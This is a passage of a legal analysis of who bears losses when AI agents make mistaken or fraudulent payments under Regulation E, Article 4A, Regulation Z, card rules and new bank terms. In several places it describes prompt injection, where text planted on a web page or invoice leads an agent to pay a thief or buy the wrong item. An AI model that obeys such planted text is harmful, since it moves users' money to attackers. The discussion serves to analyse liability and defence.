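The March transfers follow an example in the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*. According to the commentary, liability depends on the order of the transfers. If the thief had taken $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, a homeowner who reported on Friday would owe only $150.

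The first two levels do not apply if the thief never used an access device. The consumer then owes nothing if they report the theft within 60 days of the statement. The bank must extend the deadlines if the consumer has a good reason for reporting late, such as a hospital stay.

Carelessness does not raise any of these limits. A consumer keeps the same protection even after writing a PIN on the card or leaving a bank password in a file where a thief finds it.

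### Burden of proof and waivers

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act also helps the consumer in court, because section 1693g requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised or, if it was not, that the conditions for charging the consumer are met. A record that someone entered the right password may not be enough, since a thief could have entered it. The bank has an easier task if the consumer admits giving the password to an AI agent.

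Section 1693l also bars agreements that waive a consumer's rights under the Act, although a bank can promise more protection than the law requires. When the CFPB restated its position in 2021, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) suggested that banks check their customer agreements for such waivers. Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2026) makes customers responsible for all requests in their name, "whether or not authorized", but only as far as the law permits, which is very little for transfers under Regulation E.

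The bar on waivers protects only rights that the consumer has. If the furnishing exclusion applies, the transfer is not "unauthorized" and the consumer has no cap to waive. A term that forbids customers to share passwords therefore adds little to the bank's defence. It can't raise the consumer's liability for an unauthorised transfer, and the bank doesn't need it when the exclusion applies.

### Disputing a payment

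A consumer disputes a payment by reporting an "error" to the bank. The CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors* lists seven kinds of error, including an unauthorised transfer, an "incorrect" transfer, a bookkeeping mistake by the bank and a request for more information about a transfer.

The consumer can report an error by telephone within 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing it. Suppose the homeowner calls on Monday, March 9, 2026, about a missing $4,800, and the bank is open on weekdays.

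1. The bank has 10 business days, until March 23, to decide whether there was an error.
2. If it needs longer, it can take until April 23, 45 days after the call. But by March 23 it must provisionally credit the homeowner's account with the disputed amount. It can hold back up to $50 if it reasonably believes that the transfer was unauthorised.
3. If the bank finds an error, it must correct it within one business day, including any fees it charged as a result.
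4. If it finds no error, it must explain why in writing and provide the documents it relied on if the homeowner asks for them. It can then take back the credit, but for five business days after telling the homeowner it must honour certain payments that the credit would have covered.

The 45 days become 90 for debit card purchases in shops, transfers started outside the country and very new accounts. A bank may also require written confirmation of a telephone report, and it can withhold the provisional credit if the confirmation doesn't arrive within 10 business days.

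Provisional credit helps someone who needs the $4,800 for the mortgage, but the bank owes it only if it takes more than 10 business days to investigate. A bank that decides the furnishing exclusion plainly applies can reject the claim within that time and never credit the account.

The homeowner might instead argue that a $4,800 payment on a $480 invoice is an "incorrect" transfer, a term the regulation doesn't define. The transfer would clearly be incorrect if the homeowner had ordered $480 and the bank had sent $4,800, but here the homeowner's AI agent ordered $4,800 and the bank sent that amount. The homeowner's best support is the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors*, which suggests that a bank investigating a card payment in a shop could ask for the sales receipt to check that the amount matches the purchase. A transfer might therefore be incorrect even if the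 bank followed the order it received. But that comment deals with purchases at a merchant's terminal, and here the plumber's invoice was right and the homeowner's software was wrong, so a court would probably side with the bank.

The bank's investigation may also miss the most useful evidence, the homeowner's instructions to the AI agent, which are usually on the provider's servers. When a payment has gone to a payee with whom the bank has no agreement for that type of transfer, the bank normally has to check only its own records. It has to look beyond the payment order if other records, such as the account's recent history, could help. If the homeowner asks for documents held by a company that has no agreement with the bank, the bank only has to explain that it does not have them.

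### The furnishing exclusion

Suppose the homeowner gives a nephew a debit card and PIN to withdraw $50, and he withdraws $900. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the consumer is "fully liable" when someone who received an access device, "such as a family member or co-worker", exceeds the authority given. The homeowner therefore loses the whole $900, less whatever the nephew pays back.

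The homeowner can end this exposure by telling the bank that the nephew's transfers are no longer authorised. Anything he withdraws after that is unauthorised, even if he still has the card. The notice has to reach the bank, so a user who deletes an AI agent's account with its provider, or cancels the subscription, has probably not given notice. Removing the agent's access through the bank's website should count.

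This rule does not handle spending limits well. Regulation E has no equivalent of Article 4A's rule on restrictions that bind the bank. A homeowner who tells the bank that an AI agent may pay up to $500 could argue that larger transfers are "no longer authorized", but that phrase seems to describe someone whose permission has ended. The homeowner would be safer if the bank expressly agreed to accept liability for payments above the limit.

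The exclusion does not cover a person who tricks or robs the consumer to get the access device. Under the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a person-to-person payment is unauthorised if a fraudster makes it with login details stolen in a data breach or obtained by tricking the consumer. The cap therefore still applies when a consumer reads a security code to someone posing as the bank, but not to transfers made by a nephew the consumer trusted with a card.

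### Who received the access device

Applying the exclusion to an AI agent requires deciding who, if anyone, received the access device. The consumer's simplest argument is that software is not a "person", so giving it a password is not furnishing an access device to a person. That is correct, but it isn't enough to get a refund, because a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiated it. If the software is merely the consumer's tool, the consumer initiated the payment and the exclusion is irrelevant. The argument helps only if the consumer can identify some other person, such as the provider or a thief, who initiated the transfer.

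The bank's best argument is that the homeowner furnished the access device to the agent provider, which is an organisation and therefore a person. If the software then pays too much, the provider has exceeded its authority and the homeowner is fully liable until the bank receives notice. This reading fits best when the provider stores the homeowner's password and logs in from its own servers, and fits poorly when the homeowner runs the program on a home computer and the provider never receives the password. Goodwin's presumption of authorisation leads to much the same result.

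How the agent gets access could change the answer. Suppose the bank creates a separate key for the AI agent and sends it directly to the provider. The homeowner can't use this key, so it may not be an access device, and the homeowner never handed it over. The furnishing exclusion might then not apply, and the dispute would depend on whether the provider had actual authority to make the payment. The bank would reply that the homeowner requested the key, which amounts to furnishing it. There seems to be no ruling on this, but a bank that issues separate keys to control AI agents more tightly could weaken its defence against refund claims.

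In cases of fraud, the homeowner can argue that the thief initiated the transfer. This argument is strong if the thief stole the homeowner's password from the provider's servers, because the homeowner gave the password to the provider, not to the thief, and the FAQs treat payments made with login details from a data breach as unauthorised. The homeowner would owe at most $50 if they reported the theft promptly. The bakery's position after such a theft is less certain.

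Prompt injection is a harder case because the thief plants text that makes the agent use the password, without ever obtaining it. The homeowner would point out that the FAQs refer to a third party who fraudulently obtained access to the *account*, and would argue that someone who controls the software logged into an account has such access. The bank would compare the agent to the nephew. If a fraudster phones the nephew and persuades him to send money with the homeowner's card, the nephew still made the transfer, using a card the homeowner had given him.

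### The homeowner's four cases

The table shows the homeowner's likely loss if they report the payment at once and the recipient keeps the money. The last column assumes that the provider counts as the person who made the payment, that it had no authority to make the mistaken payment, and that the furnishing exclusion does not apply.

| Case | AI agent is the homeowner's tool | Homeowner gave the provider the password | Provider got its own key from the bank |
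|---|---|---|---|
| (a) $4,800 instead of $480 | $4,320 | $4,320 | At most $50 |
| (b) $480 twice | $480 | $480 | At most $50 |
| (c) Payee with a similar name | $480 | $480 | At most $50 |
| (d) Planted command | At most $50, or $480 | Probably $480 | At most $50 |

In cases (a) to (c), the homeowner bears the loss on both of the more natural readings. If the AI agent is a tool, the homeowner made the payment. If the provider made the payment, it exceeded its authority using an access device that the homeowner had furnished. Whether software resembles a legal agent therefore matters less to consumers than the definition of "unauthorized" alone suggests, because the furnishing exclusion usually removes the protection they would gain from the second reading. The amount in the last column for case (a) also assumes that a court disregards the $480 that paid a real debt.

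If the bank made the duplicate in case (b), for example by processing one order twice, the second payment would be an incorrect transfer and the bank would have to correct it. The homeowner should keep a copy of the agent's log, which could prove that the agent sent only one order.

In case (d), the tool reading is, perhaps unexpectedly, better for the homeowner than the legal agent reading. Treating the provider as the homeowner's legal agent makes it easy to say that nobody authorised a payment to the thief, but it also brings in the furnishing exclusion, under which a lack of authority no longer helps. The tool reading gives the homeowner a stronger argument that the transfer was unauthorised, because a planted command can be compared to a break-in. A planted false fact is closer to a forged invoice, and Regulation E gives little help to a consumer who pays one, since the consumer initiated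 the transfer.

Unlike the bakery, the homeowner doesn't have to prove that the breach came from elsewhere, and the bank can't defend itself by arguing that the homeowner should have checked the invoice.

Calling the bank quickly matters even when the first payment cannot be recovered, because the agent may repeat its mistake. On the furnishing reading, the bank bears the loss from any payments made after the homeowner tells it that the provider may no longer make transfers. On the tool reading, the homeowner should also disconnect the program, because payments sent by the homeowner's own software may still count as the homeowner's.

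### When the agent provider owes duties of its own

Regulation E can also apply to a company that never holds the consumer's money. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.14 Electronic fund transfer service provider not holding consumer's account*, a provider of transfer services takes on the regulation's duties if it issues an access device for the consumer's account at a bank and has no agreement with that bank about the access.

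Suppose an agent provider gives the homeowner a login to its app. The homeowner asks the app to pay the plumber, and the provider withdraws the money from the homeowner's bank account through ACH without any agreement with the bank. The section probably applies. The commentary gives the example of a company that issues a code for ordering ACH transfers by telephone from an account at another institution, and an app login serves much the same purpose as that code. The ACH network's general rules do not count as an agreement with the bank. The Oklahoma Bankers Association's *Reg E FAQs* interprets the CFPB's guidance similarly for payment apps.

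The section is harder to apply to a provider that uses the homeowner's existing bank password, because the provider could argue that the bank issued the only access device. The homeowner could answer that the provider's own login is another means of access, since it is enough to start a payment. A provider that has an agreement with the bank falls outside the section, but it may still have duties because Regulation E's definition of "financial institution" includes a company that issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfers.

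A provider covered by section 1005.14 must investigate errors and bear losses from unauthorised transfers above the consumer's liability limits. It must also reimburse any fees resulting from an error, including the bank's overdraft fees. A provider that does not send its own monthly statements must give the consumer four business days instead of two to report a lost or stolen device, and 90 days instead of 60 to report errors on the bank's statement.

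This section may give the homeowner the best claim for an honest mistake. In case (a), the bank followed its instructions, but the provider was asked to pay a $480 invoice and sent $4,800. If the provider is the institution responsible for correcting errors, a court could compare the homeowner's request with the transfer and find the transfer incorrect. The duplicate in case (b) and the wrong payee in case (c) look incorrect by the same test. The furnishing exclusion would also be awkward to apply, since the provider issued the access device. A provider might reply that its software reasonably interpreted a vague request, but that argument is weak when the invoice shows the right amount.

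This claim would weaken the homeowner's rights against the bank. When the section applies, the bank is exempt from most of Regulation E's requirements for transfers made through the provider. It mainly has to show those transfers on its statements and help the provider obtain documents. If a small provider became insolvent after a widespread fault, its users could be left without the refunds that a bank would otherwise have owed them.

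At the November banking conference, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS. Section 1005.14 could make some providers bear these losses without a new law, but it would not cover those that have agreements with banks or issue no access device.

### The CFPB and New York's suit against Citibank

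The CFPB does not appear to have stated how Regulation E applies to AI agents, so its position has to be inferred from the regulation, the official commentary and the 2021 FAQs. These sources clearly protect consumers when a criminal steals their login details, but they do not discuss consumers who willingly give those details to software that later makes a mistake. The Oklahoma Bankers Association explains that the FAQs clarify existing rules and are not meant to create new ones. A court might therefore give the FAQs limited weight on a question they do not address.

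PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are examining whether banks' liability policies for AI agents are unfair. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect AI agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and possibly lead to lawsuits.

A pending case could extend Regulation E to wires that consumers order online. New York's attorney general sued Citibank on January 30, 2024, over wires that scammers had sent from consumers' accounts. The attorney general alleges that Citibank used weak security, responded poorly to warning signs and summarily rejected customers' claims, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025).

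Citibank argued that Article 4A governs wires and that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act exempts them. New York replied that a wire has three steps: the consumer's bank debits the consumer's account, one bank pays another, and the receiving bank pays the beneficiary. Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule* (2025) explains that on New York's theory the exemption covers only the payment between banks, so the Act would still cover a fraudulent debit from the consumer's account.

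Judge Oetken of the federal trial court in Manhattan largely accepted this argument in January 2025, relying on the Act's wording and its purpose of protecting consumers. He let Citibank appeal before trial because the question was so important to the case, as he explains in his *Memorandum and Order*. The Second Circuit agreed in September 2025 to hear the appeal, according to Orrick's *Second Circuit to review whether EFTA covers online wire transfers* (2025).

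The judges "seemed responsive" to Citibank's position at oral argument on April 6, 2026, according to *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* (Perera, 2026). Judges' questions don't reliably predict their decisions, and the court does not appear to have ruled yet.

If Citibank wins, wires from a homeowner's account will stay under Article 4A and its rule on verified orders. If New York wins, the $50 limit could apply to a wire sent with a stolen password. A homeowner who had given the password to an agent provider would gain much less, because the exclusion for shared credentials would then apply to the wire.

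## Card rules, bank terms and private guarantees

Article 4A and Regulation E leave users with most of the losses from an AI agent's honest mistakes, but card rules and contracts can shift some of those losses to others. A homeowner who pays by credit card can often get the money back from the merchant through the issuing bank. American Express has also promised to cover some purchases that an AI agent gets wrong. But in late 2026, several large banks told customers that the customer is responsible for whatever an outside company's AI agent does.

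### Credit cards under Regulation Z

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50 or the amount charged before the cardholder notifies the issuer, whichever is less. Unlike Regulation E's cap, this limit doesn't rise if the cardholder reports late. The cardholder owes nothing for most unauthorised online purchases, because the issuer can charge the $50 only if it provided a way to identify the person using the card. Under the official commentary, a card number entered on a website doesn't identify the user, even with the expiry date and security code.

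The cap applies only if the person who used the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. This test is less generous to cardholders than Regulation E's, which mentions only actual authority. Under the commentary's version of the furnishing exclusion, a cardholder who lets a relative or co-worker use the card is liable for that person's overspending until the cardholder tells the issuer that the permission has ended.

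An Alabama appeals court had reached much the same result in *Martin v. American Express* (1978). Martin lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. He had also asked American Express in writing not to let charges on the account exceed $1,000. The associate charged about $5,300, and the court held Martin responsible. A homeowner who gives an agent provider a card number and a $500 limit could easily end up in Martin's position. It is more worrying that the letter to American Express didn't protect him, since a similar instruction about a business's wires could have bound a bank under Article 4A.

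Regulation Z also lets consumers dispute a charge, whether or not it was authorized, for goods or services that they or their "designee" did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. This covers missing goods, the wrong item and the wrong quantity, but not complaints about the quality of something the consumer accepted. The consumer must write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. The issuer then has two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, to resolve the dispute, and the consumer can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. With a bank transfer, the money has already left the account, so the consumer has to wait for a refund or provisional credit.

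The word "designee" could work against users of AI agents. In the simulated second-hand market, agents often confirmed deals before the goods had arrived. If an agent did that in a real purchase, the merchant might argue that the consumer's designee had accepted the goods.

The bakery has fewer of these rights. The $50 cap also covers business credit cards, although an organisation with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to accept more liability. Only consumers have the right to dispute charges for undelivered goods, so the bakery would have to rely on the card network's rules.

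### Zero liability and chargebacks

Visa and Mastercard promise cardholders that they will owe nothing for unauthorised use. This promise matters more for debit cards than for credit cards because a consumer who is slow to report a stolen debit card can owe $500 or more under Regulation E. It excludes some commercial cards and, unlike Regulation E, allows a cardholder's carelessness to count against a claim. Because the promise covers only unauthorised use, it gives little protection to a user whose AI agent spends too much.

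A chargeback, in which the issuer takes a payment back from the merchant, is more useful. Suppose the plumber accepts credit cards and the homeowner disputes a payment.

1. The homeowner tells the issuer what went wrong. The issuer usually credits the account and picks a reason from the network's list, such as fraud, non-delivery, a duplicate charge or a wrong amount.
2. The issuer recovers the money through the network from the plumber's bank, which takes it from the plumber and typically adds a fee.
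3. The plumber can accept this or send evidence, such as a signed invoice or a record that the customer approved the charge.
4. If the two banks still disagree, the network decides.

Merchants often pay even for fraud they could not have detected. When a thief uses a stolen card number online, the network's rules normally put the loss on the merchant. The issuer usually bears the loss instead if it checked the customer's identity at checkout, for example by sending a code to the customer's phone. A merchant may also give up on a small dispute because contesting it costs more than the sale was worth. If the merchant has disappeared, its bank bears the loss, so the bank has a reason to be careful about which merchants it signs up.

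The table runs the four test cases through these rules. It assumes that the homeowner's AI agent paid with the homeowner's credit card number.

| Case | Homeowner's best argument | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| (a) $4,800 instead of $480 | The invoice shows the agreed price | Plumber returns $4,320 |
| (b) $480 twice | There were two charges for one job | Plumber returns $480 |
| (c) Payee with a similar name | The other company supplied nothing | Other company returns $480 |
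| (d) Planted command | A thief started the payment through fraud, and supplied nothing | Thief's bank or the issuer bears the $480 |

These results are less certain than the table suggests. In case (a), the plumber could reply that the homeowner's own software entered $4,800, and the network might accept that. But the homeowner has a better chance than with a bank transfer, because the issuer can take the money back without a lawsuit or the plumber's consent. In case (d), the commentary treats a purchase as unauthorised if someone "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud, which describes planted text fairly well. If the issuer disagrees, the homeowner can still argue that nothing arrived.

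Some retailers are trying to avoid these costs. Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that retailers have added terms disclaiming liability when purchases made by AI go wrong. A retailer's terms can't take away the cardholder's rights against the issuer, but they may help the retailer prove that it delivered what was agreed.

Chargebacks work poorly when an AI agent buys the wrong thing from an honest shop. The shop delivered what the agent ordered, so there is no fraud or broken agreement. Such mistakes may be common. CNBC described a Visa study from November in which 22 models from 12 AI laboratories carried out shopping tasks. The agents failed about 43% of the runs. In more than half of those failures, or more than a fifth of all runs, they bought a product that did not meet the customer's requirements.

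### American Express's promise to cover agents' mistakes

American Express announced in April 2026 that it would cover mistaken purchases by AI agents. An executive told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that if a customer asks for green shoes and the agent buys red ones that the shop won't take back, American Express would bear the cost.

The short terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* set several conditions for what the company calls Agent Purchase Protection:

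- The card is a US credit card that American Express itself issued.
- The AI agent is registered with American Express and uses its developer kit.
- The agent has sent American Express a record of the intended purchase that the cardholder authenticated.
- The actual purchase deviates from that record.
- The cardholder has first started a return with the merchant, where a return is possible.

If a claim succeeds, American Express covers the full price and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused. It can refuse a claim that is fraudulent, or one where the cardholder's intent was subjective or impossible to verify, such as a request for the "best" or "really nice" shoes. It can also change the terms at any time. The short terms set no maximum payment, though American Express has said full terms will follow.

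The terms define an error by comparing the purchase with the request, and the cause does not seem to matter. If text planted on a web page makes the agent buy a watch instead of shoes, the purchase should qualify as an error. If a seller falsely claims that a cheaper pair is out of stock and the agent buys a more expensive one, the user may get no refund, because that pair could still match the request. For the same reason, the terms would not cover the one-hour layover in Goodwin's example. A more detailed request therefore gives the user more protection.

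American Express is better placed than most banks to make this promise. It will hold a record of what the cardholder asked for, whereas a bank that receives an ordinary payment order has no such record. It is also the issuer, the network and the merchant's bank, so it can follow a transaction from beginning to end. In its April announcement, American Express said it expected this visibility to reduce disputes and chargebacks for merchants. According to Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026), American Express also uses the record to check the purchase against the customer's preferences and limits before the AI agent completes the payment.

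The conditions also keep the cost down. Meta has put the average order by shoppers using its AI agent at about $200. If agents chose wrongly as often as in the Visa study and nobody could return anything, covering the mistakes would cost at least $43 per order, far more than a card company earns on a $200 sale. The promise makes financial sense only if registered agents make far fewer mistakes or shops take back most of the wrong purchases. American Express is not risking much for now, since few people had adopted AI shopping agents as of April (Fortune, 2026), and the consultancy Bain estimated in November that the agents made 0.4% of the world's online purchases.

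It is unclear whether the protection has started. In May 2026, American Express still described it as a future feature. The company's first integration under the developer kit is OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which opened to more US subscribers in December. Apetrei (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* that the user checks the final cart and confirms every purchase, and that the card's usual protections apply. These purchases are not agent payments in the narrow sense, because the user approves each one. The approval could also weaken a claim, since a customer who confirmed a cart containing the wrong item will struggle to blame the software.

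Visa, Mastercard and the large agent providers do not appear to have made a comparable promise. Mastercard's Agent Pay lets approved AI agents make card transactions, but panellists in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* said one major open question was still who absorbs the loss from an agent's mistake. A promise would be harder for Visa and Mastercard to make than for American Express, which can decide to pay claims on cards it issues. Visa and Mastercard would have to pay the claims themselves or persuade the many banks that issue their cards to do so.

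### Banks restrict outside AI agents

In October 2026, banks mainly restricted what AI agents could do, and in November several also changed their terms on who pays for losses. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), a consultant's blog post, summarises TechCrunch's report on the November changes. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), an article on a Korean news site, covers the same changes and adds the date for Wells Fargo. *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports the limits on credit cards.

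| Company | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Said it would block outside AI agents from accounts | Blocked AI agents from shopping with credit cards that customers had given them |
| Bank of America | Limited AI agents' access to deposits | |
| Citi | Said it did not allow outside AI agents to log in or make transactions | Made customers responsible for what outside AI agents do, even after a hack |
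| PNC | | Made customers responsible for what outside AI agents do |
| Citizens | | E-mailed customers a similar warning |
| Wells Fargo | | Brought new terms into force on November 24 |

JPMorgan and Bank of America also announced in October that customers would be responsible for outside agents. Inteligencia writes that the banks won't reverse a payment that an automated assistant started, even if it was a mistake.

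Of the bank terms that these reports describe in detail, Citi's put the most liability on customers. If a customer gives an outside company's AI agent access to an account, Citi treats everything the agent does as the customer's own act. The customer is also liable for what hackers do if the agent leaks the login details or is hacked. Customers don't take on this liability when they use Citi's own AI agents, so the same payment can carry a different risk depending on whose software made it. TechCrunch did not report whether the other banks make a similar exception.

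American Express belongs partly in this group. It promises to pay for registered agents' mistakes, but on November 27, according to Slashdot, it told customers that an AI agent that signs in with their credentials "may no longer be able to connect". The two policies are consistent, because American Express has no record of what the customer asked an agent that signs in as the customer to buy.

### Security and deposit income

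The banks' main reason is that they can't tell who is responsible for a payment an AI agent makes. A Citi spokesperson said the bank wanted customers to understand the risks of sharing their credentials. Albu reports that Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account and is working with agent providers to make sure customers can trace money an agent has moved. JPMorgan warned that there could be thousands of "rogue agents" and is building its own tools to protect customers before it lets outside agents in. A group of global banks had raised related concerns in September, saying that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud*).

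Critics answer that the banks are also protecting cheap deposits. Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned that AI assistants could move household cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. The average US current account pays 0.1%. Deposits that pay no interest make up 16% of the liabilities of JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. The October restrictions also followed Meta's September launch of its Muse assistant, which had increased concern about such outflows.

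The deposit explanation fits the limits on account access well but fits JPMorgan's November decision poorly, because a credit card purchase moves no deposits and normally earns the bank a fee. Concern about fraud and disputes explains that decision better, though JPMorgan may also want customers to shop through partners it has approved. Citi's exemption for its own agents is consistent with both the deposit and fraud explanations, because the bank can supervise its own software and that software is unlikely to send customers' savings to a competitor. Bank of America has said it will lift its limit once it has settled who is liable. If it then still refused agents that move savings, the deposit explanation would look much stronger.

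### Which of the new terms could hold

A bank may be free to refuse access to outside AI agents. The federal bar on waivers would not stop it, because nobody gives up a right to a refund when a bank blocks a payment. For transfers from consumers' accounts, however, most terms about who pays for losses either repeat Regulation E or try to remove a right that consumers cannot waive.

| Term | Likely effect on a consumer |
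|---|---|
| Customer bears the AI agent's own mistakes | Mostly repeats existing law |
| Customer bears theft with a password stolen from the provider | Probably void |
| Customer bears payments made after planted text hijacks the agent | Adds little |
| Bank won't reverse an AI agent's payments | Can't remove the duty to investigate |

The first term is the safest for the banks, because a homeowner who shared a password would normally bear these losses under Regulation E anyway. The term might still be too broad. For example, it might cover payments made after the homeowner has told the bank that the provider's permission has ended, when Regulation E makes the bank bear those losses.

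Citi's clause on hacks is the most open to legal challenge. Regulation E's cap very probably still applies when a thief steals the password from the provider, and a contract can't raise it. Citi could argue that the customer agreed in advance to treat everything done through the tool as authorised, but a court would probably see that agreement as a waiver of the cap. Actual authority depends on what the customer led the person making the payment to believe, and the customer did nothing to make the thief believe the payment was allowed.

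The new clause's wording could narrow this conflict. If it applies only as far as the law permits, as the clause in Citi's agreement for online transfers does, a court could enforce it without making consumers pay for most thefts. It would then apply mainly to payments outside Regulation E, such as wires (unless New York wins its case).

A bank term about planted text changes little. If a court decides that the thief made the transfer, the term can't remove the cap on the customer's liability. If the court decides that the provider made it, the bank doesn't need the term.

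A bank can refuse to reverse a payment the customer authorised, but it must investigate when the customer reports an unauthorised transfer. Automatically rejecting every claim that involves an AI agent would breach that duty, even if most of those claims would have failed.

Citi's exemption for its own agents also partly repeats the law. If Citi's software turned a $480 instruction into a $4,800 payment, the bank would have to correct the error even without the exemption.

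Federal law similarly limits credit card terms. Under the Truth in Lending Act, cardholders owe nothing for unauthorised use beyond what the Act allows, and the issuer has to prove that a disputed use was authorised. The bakery has no comparable federal protection for its bank account and has to rely on Article 4A's limits on a bank's standard terms.

### Regulators' response

Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed the October restrictions, though officials also thought the law might need to clarify how customers authorise autonomous software and who pays when it goes wrong. The inquiry into whether the banks' liability policies are unfair, which PYMNTS reported in December, is compatible with that reaction, because a regulator can approve of a bank keeping unknown software out of accounts and still object when the bank makes customers pay for a hack.

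Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that the federal banking agencies left AI agents out of their guidance during the year. In September, state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach.

Federal law treats a bank's practice as unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid, and if its benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury. For ordinary mistakes, banks can reasonably argue that customers can avoid the risk by not giving their passwords to software. That argument is weaker for the clause on hacks, because customers can't inspect a provider's security. Even if no court would enforce the clause, it could cost customers money, because those who believe it may never claim a refund that the law guarantees.

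## Why losses are placed where they are, and whether the reasons hold for agents

Under both Article 4A and Regulation E, the user normally bears the loss when an AI agent makes an honest mistake. Whether that makes sense depends on what such rules are for. The legal scholars Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin offered an answer in *A Theory of Loss Allocation for Consumer Payments* (1987). Facciolo's *Unauthorized Payment Transactions and Who Should Bear the Losses* explains that their theory rests on three principles.

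- Loss spreading: a $4,800 loss can cost a household its mortgage payment, but a bank with a million customers can cover it for about half a cent each.
- Loss reduction: the loss should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to do so. Lawyers call this party the cheapest avoider.
- Loss imposition: settling a claim costs money too. A fixed sum is cheap to apply, while a rule that depends on who was careless needs evidence and often a lawyer.

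Cooter and Rubin concluded that the bank should bear the whole loss if only the bank can prevent it. If the customer can help prevent it, the two should share the loss, with a low limit on the customer's share. Liability would be strict in both cases, meaning that it would not depend on who was careless.

### How the two systems weigh these aims

Regulation E follows this advice closely for theft. The consumer's share is small, carelessness doesn't raise it, and the bank can spread the rest over all its customers. The law professor Ronald Mann, whom Facciolo quotes, says such rules rest on the premise that even consumers who bear none of the loss still have enough reason to be careful. Mann suggests this could be true because reversing a charge is a nuisance, or because consumers doubt banks will pay.

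The furnishing exclusion is harsher, but the theory can justify it in ordinary cases. A homeowner who lends a card to a nephew can judge the nephew's honesty far better than the bank can.

Article 4A gives more weight to prevention. According to its official comment, banks are responsible for designing security procedures because they are best placed to evaluate them, and customers are responsible for supervising their staff and guarding their codes. A customer whose supervision or safeguards fail can't escape the loss by proving that it took care. Spreading losses matters less because a business can hold reserves or buy insurance, though a large manufacturer can do so more easily than a bakery.

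Article 4A's greatest weakness is the cost of settling claims. Appeals courts ruled on the banks' procedures three years after the theft in *Patco* and four years after the theft in *Choice Escrow*. Rubin (1997) argues in *The Code, the Consumer, and the Institutional Structure of the Common Law* that the Uniform Commercial Code's way of enforcing rights severely disadvantages consumers who seek its remedies.

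The theory explains these rules better than it explains how payment rules originate. Facciolo, for example, traces the $50 limit on credit card losses to a view in the early 1970s that a card was mainly a way to borrow. A rule's survival is therefore weak evidence that it suits AI agents.

### Who can prevent an agent's mistakes

| Party | What it controls | What it usually can't see or control |
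|---|---|---|
| User | Choice of agent, instructions, limits | How often the software makes mistakes |
| Bank | Security procedure, monitoring | What the user asked for |
| Agent provider | Choice of model, testing, checks before payment | What the user meant by a vague request |

The comparison with the nephew fails here because the homeowner has known the nephew for years but knows almost nothing about the software's faults. The provider can study those faults, and one repair protects every user. The provider's choice of model also determines much of the software's error rate, since some models are misled by false product claims far more often than others.

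To illustrate the cheapest avoider argument, suppose an agent pays invoices of $480 each, and one payment in 100 goes to the wrong party and is never recovered. The provider can add an automatic check that costs 5 cents per payment and halves the mistakes. The user can review every payment, which takes $3 worth of time per payment and catches nine mistakes in ten.

| Precaution | Cost per payment | Expected loss per payment | Total |
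|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $4.80 | $4.80 |
| User reviews | $3.00 | $0.48 | $3.48 |
| Provider's check | $0.05 | $2.40 | $2.45 |
| Both | $3.05 | $0.24 | $3.29 |

The provider's check alone is cheapest overall, and a provider that bears the loss will install it. If the user bears the loss, the provider saves 5 cents by leaving the check out, unless users can tell which agents have it and will pay for it. But if a review took only 20 cents' worth of time, using both precautions would be cheapest, at 49 cents in total. Cooter and Rubin would divide the loss in that case.

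Both systems allocate losses mainly between customers and banks, and they predate companies that sell software that can decide on a payment. Neither system normally makes the provider of such software pay, although section 1005.14 of Regulation E may apply to some providers.

Loss spreading is a weaker reason to make the provider bear the loss. A large provider could add the expected cost of mistakes to its subscription price, but a small one could fail after a single fault that misdirected thousands of payments. A big bank would survive the same loss. The bank could serve both aims by refunding the customer and then recovering the money from the provider.

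Agents also make claims harder to settle. Deciding whether a $4,800 payment was a mistake requires comparing it with the user's instruction to the agent, which the bank usually doesn't have. The comparison is easy if the user asked the agent to pay an attached invoice, but if the instruction was to pay bills in whatever order suits the user best, every payment could be disputed.

### Leaving the loss with users

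Several participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium said it was too early to write laws against hypothetical harms. Waiting leaves most losses with users. The argument for leaving losses with them is that they choose the agent, write its instructions and set its limits. If they pay for its mistakes, they will choose more carefully, and unreliable agents will lose customers.

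Competition works this way only if users can compare agents. In the example, a user who doesn't review payments should be willing to pay 5 cents for a check that saves $2.40, but no public figure shows which agents have one. Supporters of waiting can reply that independent tests, such as Visa's study of shopping agents, are starting to fill this gap, and that a statute written now could lock in the wrong rule for decades.

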